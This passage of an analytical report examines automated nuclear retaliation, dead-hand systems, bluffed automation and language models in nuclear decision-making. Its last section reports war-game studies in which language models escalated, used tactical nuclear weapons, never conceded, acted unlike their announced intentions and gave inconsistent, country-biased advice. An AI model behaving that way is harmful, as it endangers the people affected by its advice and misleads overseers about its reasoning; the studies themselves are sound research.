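Officers at the base could at least wait, try another line or send a messenger, but they would be frightened and short of information, so they could also make the wrong decision. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use* warned that giving lower commanders launch authority in a crisis could raise the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation. Keeping people in the system therefore reduces the danger created by the law's broad condition but does not remove it.

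Kim may want the condition to be broad. If South Korea and the United States cannot tell whether hitting a particular radar or radio mast would trigger a nuclear strike, they have a reason to avoid even small raids. The Institute for the Study of War thinks a stronger deterrent could embolden North Korea to provoke them more. But Kim's own officers may be just as unsure which attacks require them to fire.

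## Would a one-man regime hand launch authority to a machine?

If only Kim Jong Un can order a nuclear launch, an enemy who kills him may prevent retaliation. If his officers can order one too, North Korea can still retaliate after his death, but the officers gain power over him while he is alive. Any dictator with nuclear weapons would face this problem, but it is worst in a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one ruler, not a party or army, controls appointments and major decisions. Sole control of the weapons also protects such a ruler at home, because plotters who killed him might be left with missiles they could not fire.

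### Assertive and delegative control

Peter Feaver, who described the always/never dilemma, also distinguished two ways of running a nuclear force. Under assertive control, leaders keep the power to launch to themselves, for instance by holding the codes or storing warheads away from the missiles. Under delegative control, they give that power to officers, who can launch without a new order.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), Vipin Narang objects that analysts sort states into one of two categories of nuclear control, when control changes over time. He argues that every state at some point gives its forces the ability to use nuclear weapons, whether or not it also gives them the authority. The ability matters more than the authority to a ruler who fears a coup, because rebels would act without permission.

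The timing matters to other countries too. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has formally crossed a red line.

### The case for replacing officers

Autocrats often organise their armies to prevent coups, even if the armies then fight less well. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. A ruler may promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, or set up several forces that keep one another in check. Horowitz draws on coup-proofing research by Caitlin Talmadge and others to argue that machines could appeal to such rulers.

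In Horowitz's example from conventional war, a ruler who sends out a fighter squadron must arm pilots who could turn on him, whereas a few loyalists in a central command post could operate a larger force of uncrewed aircraft. In nuclear forces, an autocrat may fear that soldiers who secretly oppose him would disobey a launch order. Automation would reduce the number of people needed to carry it out. Horowitz thinks autocrats might therefore accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear systems, although they may be sceptical at first because they dislike delegating power to anything.

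Enemies also wonder whether a dictator's officers would obey him. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British analysts thought Saddam Hussein might order the use of any remaining chemical and biological weapons as a final act of vengeance. They added, in an assessment quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, that their use would depend partly on his commanders' willingness to obey. Iraq turned out to have no such stockpiles, but an attacker who doubts that a nuclear state's officers would obey will take its threats less seriously, and giving launch authority to a machine could remove that doubt.

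Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, suggests that a regime afraid of a coup or foreign interference might automate so that only a small circle of trusted officials is involved. He gives China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples, but only North Korea is clearly a personalist regime. A party rules China, and the army dominates nuclear decisions in Pakistan. Johnson sees automation as a way for China to keep launch authority at the centre, which might give it a reason to automate but doesn't show that it has. He finds no sign that China has pre-delegated launch authority to officers.

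### Whom the ruler would still have to trust

A ruler who trusts nobody would still depend on the people who build and run the machine. Engineers write the launch conditions, technicians maintain the sensors and communication lines, and somebody guards the off switch. Any of them could disable the system before a coup or sell its secrets to an enemy. They would be easier to watch than a whole missile force because there are fewer of them, but each could do more damage.

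Horowitz acknowledges that centralised machines also fit badly with the practice of setting rival forces against one another. He adds that Leninist regimes such as China tend not to do this, so they may be even more drawn to centralisation. If he is right, a ruling party might be more likely to automate than a lone dictator.

Saddam's Iraq suggests that a personalist regime might run an automated launch system badly. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) summarises research based on Iraqi files and on interviews after the 2003 invasion. Senior officers said that Saddam had chosen commanders of the Special Republican Guard, which protected him from internal threats, through nepotism and for their stupidity and cowardice. He discouraged senior officers from communicating with one another, and his advisers believed that they would survive only if they never gave him bad news.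 Officers who aren't clever enough to plot against a ruler may also be unable to maintain a network of sensors, and an engineer who found a fault in it might not report it. The rulers with the most reason to replace their officers with a machine may therefore be the least likely to hear that it is unsafe.

A coup could also set the machine off. Plotters might cut the ruler's communications and shell his palace, and a dead hand designed to react to conventional attacks could misidentify this as a foreign decapitation strike. Some rulers might welcome the danger because it would help deter plotters, though it would not stop those who had won over the guard at the off switch.

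An automated launch system protects the ruler only if his enemies believe beforehand that it would retaliate, and so decide not to attack. It cannot save his life once an attack has begun, though it can still retaliate.

He would also lose the option of bluffing. Sagan (2000), in *The Commitment Trap*, argues that a nuclear threat deters because the leader who makes it would damage his reputation by backing down, which also makes him more likely to use nuclear weapons if deterrence fails. A human leader can still accept the damage and back down. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, but he stayed ambiguous in public. A ruler with a working automated launch system could keep the option of bluffing only by secretly leaving the system off.

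### Saddam Hussein's advance orders

In April 1990 Saddam told a group of visiting American senators that he had given a standing order to retaliate against Israel, according to Iraqi media accounts reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Said to Have Standing Orders for Attack on Israel*. If Israel hit Iraq with an atomic bomb, the commanders of air and missile bases were to strike back without waiting for an order from above, because the attack might hit the leadership while it was meeting in Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the order concerned chemical ones. As quoted, Saddam was careless about the condition, first specifying an atomic bomb but then saying the order applied if Israel "bombs any base or any Iraqi city".

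Saddam issued further instructions in January 1991, as an American-led coalition prepared to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An Iraqi missile commander describes them in a memoir translated in the CIA's *Iraqi Commander Memoirs on Missiles* (1998). On 8 January the commander received a presidential instruction to have "special warheads" ready to use as soon as an order came, or if there was a massive strike against Iraq. On 12 January he met Saddam, who answered his questions and told him that Iraq would respond to an attack with conventional weapons first.

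Saddam also named others who could order an attack, so that operations could continue if his headquarters came under fire. They were the defence minister, the members of the regional command (the ruling party's leadership in Iraq) and, later, the military chief of staff. The memoir does not make clear whether they could order the use of special warheads. Saddam ran the arrangement through his personal staff. The commander settled details of the codes with one of Saddam's bodyguards and had a direct telephone line to the president's exchange.

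The coalition began bombing on 17 January, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel the next day, all with conventional warheads. United Nations inspectors later verified that Iraq had produced 50 chemical and 25 biological missile warheads. According to the Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the CIA concluded that Iraq had planned to use such weapons in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Baghdad, but found no evidence that its leaders ordered their use during the war. No nuclear attack came, so the war did not test whether the officers would have carried out the plan. Saddam's reasons for not ordering a chemical attack anyway are still disputed. Iraqi officials credited American nuclear threats, but Sagan considers the evidence inconclusive.

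These events show the value of an officer who can ask what an order means. A machine set on 8 January to respond to a "massive strike" could well have fired on 17 January, because the coalition's bombing was massive by any ordinary standard. Saddam could have reset it first, but only if someone had noticed the ambiguity and dared to raise it with him.

Saddam's orders also count against the idea that a ruler who distrusts his officers will refuse to delegate to them. He had informers in every unit, yet he still gave his officers advance orders. But as far as is known, he had no machine that could have carried out those orders instead, so nobody can say whether he would have preferred one to his officers.

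### The Soviet leadership and the American presidents

The Soviet Union came closer to automating retaliation, but no single man ruled it when work on its Perimeter system began in the 1970s. Leonid Brezhnev shared power with the other members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, and had helped remove his predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1964. Fear of disloyal officers does not seem to have been the main motive, since Perimeter left the last decision to a bunker crew.

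Collective rule may also have helped stop the fully automatic version, which Marshal Akhromeev reportedly rejected after a senior party official approved it. A general who blocked one of Saddam's favourite projects would have taken a much greater personal risk.

American presidents gave senior officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, traces this pre-delegation to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. American war plans involved thousands of air-defence weapons, and approaching Soviet bombers would have left little time to consult the president. Eisenhower signed a written authorisation in May 1957 and approved instructions for other kinds of attack in late 1959.

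The 1959 instructions mainly concerned a nuclear first strike that made immediate communication between the president and responsible defence officials impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The orders for Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had two conditions much like a dead hand's: officers had to authenticate that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, and contact with the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to be impossible, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Unlike with a dead hand, a commander judged whether both conditions held. Under the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander also had to warn his crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

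Eisenhower worried that his commanders would pass the authority further down. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that he did not want officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive it without specific presidential approval. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific from Hawaii and regularly lost contact with Washington, did give similar authority to officers below him for when they lost contact with Hawaii.

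Pre-delegation appears to have continued under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements of it still existed. This fits Horowitz's view that democracies rely on professional officers. But it is weak support, because no reliable machine was available to Eisenhower in the 1950s.

### A deputy, a standing order and a machine

A ruler who wants retaliation to be possible after his death can name a deputy to decide in his place, give several officers a standing order to fire under stated conditions, or give launch authority to a machine.

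| | Named deputy | Standing order to several officers | Automated launch system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow if he must confirm the ruler's death and then reach the forces | Faster, because crews need no new order, but they must judge the situation | Fastest to decide, though missiles may still need preparation |
| Loyalty | Rests on one person, who gains power if the ruler dies | Rests on many people, each with some power to rebel | Rests on engineers, technicians and guards |
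| Reversibility | He can wait, negotiate or call off an attack | Officers can wait or refuse, but a new leader may be unable to reach them | Only someone with a working off switch can stop it |
| Risk of error | One person may misjudge the situation | Any one of the officers may misjudge it | Sensors or launch conditions may fail, with nobody to notice |

Speed is a fairly weak argument for handing the decision to a machine. The Iraqi commander allowed eight hours between receiving orders and launching, so saving him a few minutes of thought would have made little difference. Modern missiles can be ready much sooner, but a state needs a decision within minutes only if it plans to launch on warning.

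Disloyalty may also be less of an obstacle than a suspicious ruler thinks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each officer has a 50% chance of obeying after the ruler's death and a 1% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis. If ten officers each control a missile and decide independently, the chance that at least one retaliates is 99.9%. The chance that at least one fires by mistake is nearly 10%, compared with 1% for a single deputy. A ruler who needs only one missile to get through could rely on officers he hardly trusts, but he would have to accept a much greater risk of accidents. In practice the officers would hear the same rumours and share some of the same loyalties, so both figures would probably be lower.

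A single deputy is safer in this respect and can also end a war, but he is the most dangerous person to appoint if the ruler fears a coup. The ruler could choose a relative. He could also keep the deputy's name secret until a crisis, but officers might not obey a man they hadn't known was the deputy.

A personalist ruler who did automate would more likely combine a machine with a few trusted people than let it launch alone. Like Perimeter, the system could pass launch authority to a small crew when its conditions were met. The ruler could choose the crew himself and keep them away from usable weapons until then, and they could still refuse to fire on a false signal. This would make retaliation less certain but lower the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

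### Regime type and the shortage of cases

Feaver wrote in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* that reliable data on new nuclear states' command systems were scarce, so he deduced what would shape them. The argument about dictators and machines still rests mostly on deduction. Saddam was a personalist ruler but had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter but was under collective rule. Stalin and Mao were powerful individual rulers with nuclear weapons, but Stalin died in 1953, before the technology was ready, and Mao's China kept its warheads apart from its missiles.

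North Korea is the clearest current case, but outsiders do not know what it has built. Even proof that Kim had automated his launch system would not show that one-man rule was the reason, because he also has a small arsenal and an enemy that openly plans to kill him. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare North Korea with a one-man regime whose arsenal was secure, or with a democracy whose arsenal was vulnerable. Israel is a poor example of the second, despite its small territory, because it reportedly has nuclear weapons on submarines and keeps its command arrangements secret.

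## Announced, secret and pretended automation

A leader who automates retaliation to deter an attack has to convince enemies that the system exists. A nuclear threat against another nuclear state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably ruin the state that made it. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader could make such a threat more believable by giving up some control over what happens next, and automating retaliation is one way to do that.

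In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) also retells Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump unless he gets his way, the other has little reason to believe him, since both would die. But the climber making the threat can step closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in before that happens.

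An automated launch system launches if the rival crosses a stated line, so no leader can lose his nerve at the last moment. It might also launch when nobody has crossed the line, and this risk frightens the rival as a cliff edge frightens a climber's partner. But the climber can step back once his partner gives in, whereas a rival that gives in to an automated threat stays in danger until somebody switches the system off.

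Leaders can commit themselves to a nuclear threat in milder ways than automation, such as threatening in public, putting missiles on high alert or delegating launch authority to officers, but a person must still decide to launch. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes Reiter's argument that a machine solves this problem because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

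Automating launch decisions deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. Slate quotes the line and adds that a secret machine is useful only for retaliation, not for deterrence.

### Why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret

The Soviet Union kept its dead-hand system secret. Nobody told George Shultz, who was the American secretary of state when it entered service. In his interview with Raz, Thompson gives three reasons for the secrecy. Soviet officials were so secretive that they did not even tell their own arms negotiators. If the Americans had known about the system, they would have had a better chance of disabling, tricking or destroying it. And Thompson thinks its main purpose was to stop Soviet leaders from launching on a false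 alarm, which it could do without the Americans knowing about it. He contrasts it with the American airborne command post, which would also have allowed retaliation after Washington was destroyed. The United States told the Soviet Union about that aircraft to deter an attack.

Any state with a dead hand would fear sabotage, so that fear is probably the best reason to expect a real system to stay at least partly hidden.

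A secret system can reassure the leaders who own it, and so perhaps help them wait out a doubtful alarm, but it cannot deter an attacker who does not know about it. In the earlier model, automation raised a weak state's chance of retaliating from 0.30 to 0.80. If the rival still believes the chance is 0.30, it attacks, and the state has accepted a risk of mistaken launch without gaining any deterrence.

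A state might hope to keep the system secret in peacetime and reveal it in a crisis. The Soviet documents that Podvig cites describe a similar arrangement, in which leaders would announce an automatic mode to the adversary. But an announcement made for the first time in a crisis would look like a bluff. If Soviet leaders had made one, American analysts would have had some old records to check. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984, in what looked like an ordinary test but was an exercise of Perimeter. Tracking data can show that a rocket flew, but not whether a person or a machine ordered the launch.

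Blair's disclosure met with doubt even though it rested on scores of long interviews with Russian officers. According to a *New York Times* report carried by the Roanoke Times (1993), some American intelligence analysts thought the system's existence unlikely but possible. They were too sceptical about whether the rockets and bunkers existed, but probably right to doubt that a machine would make the decision to launch.

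### Experiments on the British public and Parliament

No state is known to have used an automated nuclear threat to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied such threats with survey experiments. Horowitz is the political scientist who expects insecure states to automate more. In the experiments' scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

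Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

The first study surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023. Schwartz and Horowitz report that automation raised by 12.3 percentage points the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. It raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by just over 13 points. The share of respondents strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%, though between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), an article for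 general readers, reports that automation raised the threat's credibility by over 13 points among more than 1,000 people, which may be the second study's result.

That second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, because a real system might have an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy the threat.

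In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament read both versions in random order. The preprint gives their average estimates.

| | Putin decides | Automated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% | Not significant |
| Chance of a mistaken launch | 26.3% | 28.2% | Not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | | About 9 points lower | Significant |

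The same MPs had put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after a warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the threat explicit therefore raised its credibility more than automating it did.

Oddly, MPs became less willing to defy a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. The result could also be chance. If automation had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about 2% of the time, which is only modest evidence against chance in a study that tested three outcomes on 117 people.

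The experiments also don't test the use of automation most likely to tempt a weak state, which is retaliating after a decapitation strike. In the scenario, Russia is the attacker and is trying to keep what it has seized, much as Pakistan hoped its arsenal would make India accept the troops Pakistan had sent into Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1999. In such cases, the opponent doubts whether a leader would be willing to carry out the threat. An enemy planning a decapitation strike may be sure that the victim would want to retaliate and doubt only that it could. Schwartz and Horowitz leave that case to future research.

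British respondents' answers may not apply to the United States or South Korea, and people answering a questionnaire about 2030 don't face the danger they are asked about. The biggest simplification is the intelligence report, because a real government would have to work out for itself whether the system existed and was switched on.

### How far a claim should move a rival

A state can easily claim to have automated retaliation. If adversaries believe a false claim, it deters them without the risk of a mistaken automated launch, so Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to have an incentive to bluff. A state without such a system has nearly as much reason to claim one as a state that has built one.

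Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sees a 10% chance that a weak state has automated its retaliation. It thinks a state with such a system would announce it 90% of the time, and a state without one would make the same announcement 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would have the system and 90 of them would announce it. Of the 900 without it, 720 would falsely announce one. Only 90 of the 810 announcements, or 11%, would be true, so an announcement would raise the rival's estimate from 10% to just 11%.

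In the earlier model, this helps little. The rival gains 50 from attacking and loses 100 if the target retaliates, so it attacks whenever it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 0.5. That chance is 0.30 without automation and 0.80 with it.

| What the rival has learned | Belief that the system exists | Expected chance of retaliation | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0.35 | Yes |
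| An announcement that 80% of states without a system would make | 11% | 0.36 | Yes |
| An announcement that only 20% of them would make | 33% | 0.47 | Yes |
| The cheap announcement and a revealing intercept | 60% | 0.60 | No |

The last row assumes that the intercept is twelve times as likely to turn up if the system exists as if it does not. This rival is deterred only if it is more than 40% sure that the system exists, and statements alone do not make it that sure, even when the penalty for lying is large enough to put off most bluffers.

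Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a claim of automation can work without anyone being certain it is true. This holds for a rival that was already close to holding back. If the rival stood to gain only 35.5 from attacking, even the easily made announcement would be just enough to deter it. But a state would be unwise to rely on its enemy being that close to holding back.

### What could make a claim believable

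Some of the conditions that Schwartz and Horowitz list would make automation seem more likely even before a state claimed to have it. Recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible, a leader who is losing a war may seem ready to gamble, and an autocrat who distrusts his army has a motive. These conditions make a false claim just as believable as a true one, since a leader who is bluffing may also be losing a war or distrust his army.

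A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at risk, because if a state is caught lying, others will be less likely to believe its next claim. But a lie about having a dead hand is hard to catch. Outsiders might learn that there was no machine only after an attack had killed the leadership, when the leader would have no reputation left to protect. In the Estonian scenario, NATO could cross the line and see that nothing happened, but Russia could say that it had switched the system off in time.

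A test in which missiles received an order and launched without any action by a crew would be evidence that the equipment existed. It would not show that nobody in a distant control room had approved the test launch, or that the system was on in a later crisis. Information that the owner did not mean to release, such as an intercepted message or an informer's report, is probably the best evidence available, but a determined bluffer could fake this too by staging radio traffic or feeding a story to a known spy.

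The owner could settle the matter by showing its rival how the system works, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share their source code, in case an enemy finds a weakness in it. Perimeter, for example, passed launch authority to a bunker crew only if every link to the leadership had failed. An attacker who knew this could try to keep one link working, or imitate one, so that the crew never received the authority. An attacker who knew where the sensors were could jam or destroy them first. Poor states would be especially vulnerable, because they can afford few spare sensors and transmitters.

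A state can avoid part of this problem by proving only that a launch order would get through, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about its airborne command post. An attacker considering a first strike cares whether retaliation is likely, and it makes little difference whether an officer or a machine would order it. Proving that no human is involved strengthens deterrence only if the attacker thinks the officers would disobey or could be talked into surrender.

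### Claims and machines since the Cold War

Below, we sort the known cases by whether anyone has claimed the system and whether there is good evidence that it exists.

| | Good evidence that the state built it | Not known to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Perimeter since 2011, when the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was on duty | North Korea's automatic retaliation; the fully automatic Soviet trigger that Korobushin described in 1992 |
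| Not claimed | Perimeter in the 1980s | No known case in the other nuclear states |

Perimeter's place in the top row is secure only for the original Soviet system, because nobody outside Russia can check its present condition. North Korea's promise could be true without an automated system if its officers have standing orders to retaliate. Korobushin's account comes closest to a documented false claim, but he may have been mistaken, and he was talking to researchers, not threatening anyone.

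The bottom right cell is the least informative, because a state that appears to belong there may be hiding an automated system. In the 1980s an outsider would have put the Soviet Union there. A government that has promised to keep humans in control might also have a reason to hide such a system, since admitting to it would reveal a broken promise.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, gave the most prominent recent hint of automated retaliation in July 2025. President Trump had shortened his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine from 50 days to 10. RFE/RL reports that Medvedev called each new ultimatum "a threat and a step toward war", and that Trump told him to "watch his words". According to The Blaze's *Unintended consequences*, Medvedev replied that Trump should remember his favourite films about "The Walking Dead" and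 how dangerous the "non-existent in nature 'Dead Hand'" could be.

On 1 August, Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were "more than just that" (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, 2025). He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, and the navy declined to comment. In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, Lavikainen (2025) wrote that it was unclear what the order involved, but called it a surprisingly strong signal that was useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion.

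The Kremlin played down the submarines three days later (Shelton, 2025, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*). Its spokesman also said that Putin's position on foreign policy was the definitive one (Meduza, 2025, *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric*), so Medvedev's words carried little official weight.

Medvedev had told Washington nothing new about Perimeter, and his ironic tone made the threat easy to disown. By the reasoning above, it should hardly have changed what American officials believed. Trump's order does not show that it did, since a president may doubt a threat but still respond to avoid looking weak. Still, an unverifiable hint was enough to draw a nuclear signal in return, at least in public.

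### Disbelieving a real system and believing in a false one

A rival that disbelieves a true claim of automation may attack a state that will retaliate. In the example, the easily made announcement leaves the rival expecting a 0.36 chance of retaliation when the real chance is 0.80. The rival attacks to gain 50, although the true expected damage is 80. It might also set off the system unintentionally, as in the earlier example of a limited South Korean raid.

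The consequences of this error are so severe that a careful government may act on claims it mostly disbelieves, which gives a bluffer leverage. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the MPs' caution to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God than to risk damnation. But giving in to a bluff encourages other states to bluff. If many states make false claims, a state that wants to be believed may have to build a system and find a way to prove that it exists.

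Believing a false claim could start a war. In the earlier model, the rival's gain from destroying the machine first rose from 50 to 85 when it feared the machine might fire by mistake. A rival that is only 60% sure the machine exists would count 60% of that extra 35, which makes its gain 71, against expected damage of 60. The intercept that prevented an attack in the table would now give the rival reason to attack a machine that nobody had built. The bluffing state could try to prevent the attack by admitting that it had lied, but its rival would have no better way to verify the admission than the original claim.

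## Fixed rules, machine learning and language models in nuclear systems

When a state claims or denies having "AI" in its nuclear command, it could mean fixed rules that engineers wrote, software fitted to data, or a language model. These fail in different ways, so evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. Horowitz points out that people tend to use "AI" for whatever computers cannot yet do, and to call the same thing programming once it works, as happened with chess. He refers to "rule-based AI systems" but also writes that Perimeter and the Soviet false alarm of 1983 did not involve AI, by which he seems to mean machine learning.

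### One warning, three kinds of software

Suppose a satellite detects four bright heat sources near a rival's missile field during a tense week. Radar shows nothing yet, and the rival announced an exercise in the area two days ago. Somebody has to work out whether an attack is under way.

A rule-based system would compare the readings with conditions its designers wrote down. The rules might count three or more heat sources above a set brightness as a possible attack, and require radar to confirm it before the highest alarm sounds. The system would therefore report a possible attack and wait for the radar. It would ignore the exercise, because nobody wrote a rule about exercises. Such a system typically fails when an event its designers never foresaw meets the conditions. Afterwards, an engineer can trace which condition the readings met and rewrite it, although this may be slow in an old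 system with thousands of rules.

A classifier is machine-learning software that sorts inputs into categories. Its designers would train it on sensor readings labelled "launch" or "not a launch", and it would give each new reading a score, say 0.93 for a launch. Someone would still have to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. A classifier might pick up differences between a missile's exhaust and a forest fire that nobody could write down as rules. But it can also give a high score to something unlike any of its training examples, and Horowitz says those examples would have to come from simulations. Engineers can read every number inside the classifier and test how the score changes when they alter an input, but they usually cannot extract a reason in words. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese researcher whom Su and colleagues cite, thinks this opacity would make people doubt the system's decisions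 in an emergency.

A language model would work mainly from text. An officer might give it the satellite and radar reports, the announcement of the exercise and recent intelligence, and ask what was happening. The model could take the exercise into account and give a fluent answer with reasons. It could also invent a detail, or give a different answer if the officer reworded or repeated the question. The reasons it gave might not be what produced the answer. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, Payne (2026) found evidence both for and against a link between the models' stated reasoning and their choices.

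A single system can combine these kinds of software. A dead hand could follow a fixed rule, such as launching after a nuclear explosion and an hour of silence, but use a classifier to decide whether an explosion was nuclear. Its engineers could fully explain the rule and still not know why the classifier had classified an explosion as nuclear.

### What states use today

Fixed rules have been used the longest in nuclear command, in both Soviet and American systems. Machine learning comes closest to nuclear command in early warning. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that many nuclear states had explored AI for early warning, but that AI was not yet directly linked to their efforts to launch on warning. China is thought to be building a layered network of radars and satellites and combining their data at regional command posts, a task that ordinary software could also do. According to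 AI Frontiers, the Chinese military is developing a network for conventional war that uses AI to merge data from land, sea, air and space units.

Machine learning in conventional weapons already affects nuclear forces. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance and target recognition, at Pakistan. One strike targeted an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The time was short because the missile was fast and had a short distance to travel. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan has a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI, but faster software could not have shown what kind of warhead the missile carried. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones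 to damage Russian early-warning radars, warning aircraft and strategic bombers.

Militaries already use language models to assist staff. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne, speaking about militaries in general, says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but that models already support decisions and shape strategists' discussions. US Strategic Command's promise to speed up decisions with AI could refer to any kind of software.

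Much less is public about the other nuclear states' use of language models, but given the secrecy, this is only weak evidence that they do not use them. Their public statements are mostly about what they will not automate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Ten months earlier, Su and colleagues had found no clear official position from Russia or India either, so the count may reflect newer statements or a looser standard. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use would not stop an officer from using a language model to summarise intelligence.

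### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

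In Payne's longer and more elaborate game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

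At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 16 games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule that simulated accidents made its chosen action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent.

The scoring encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A real leader who used a tactical nuclear weapon could not count on gaining territory. But the models' behaviour also varied under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of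 its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

In a simpler but larger test, Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation, with real states as the decision-makers. They asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

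The answers depended heavily on which state the model was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats or use an average of 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences between states may be appropriate, because Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use. Still, the advice a North Korean officer got from such a model might reflect foreign writing that portrays his country as reckless.

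The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

The 95% rate of nuclear use is a share of games, while the rate of under 2% is a share of answers. A game in Payne's study had about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. At 10% per choice, about 96% of games would. The rest of the difference could come from the scoring, the pressure of a continuing contest or the choice of models.

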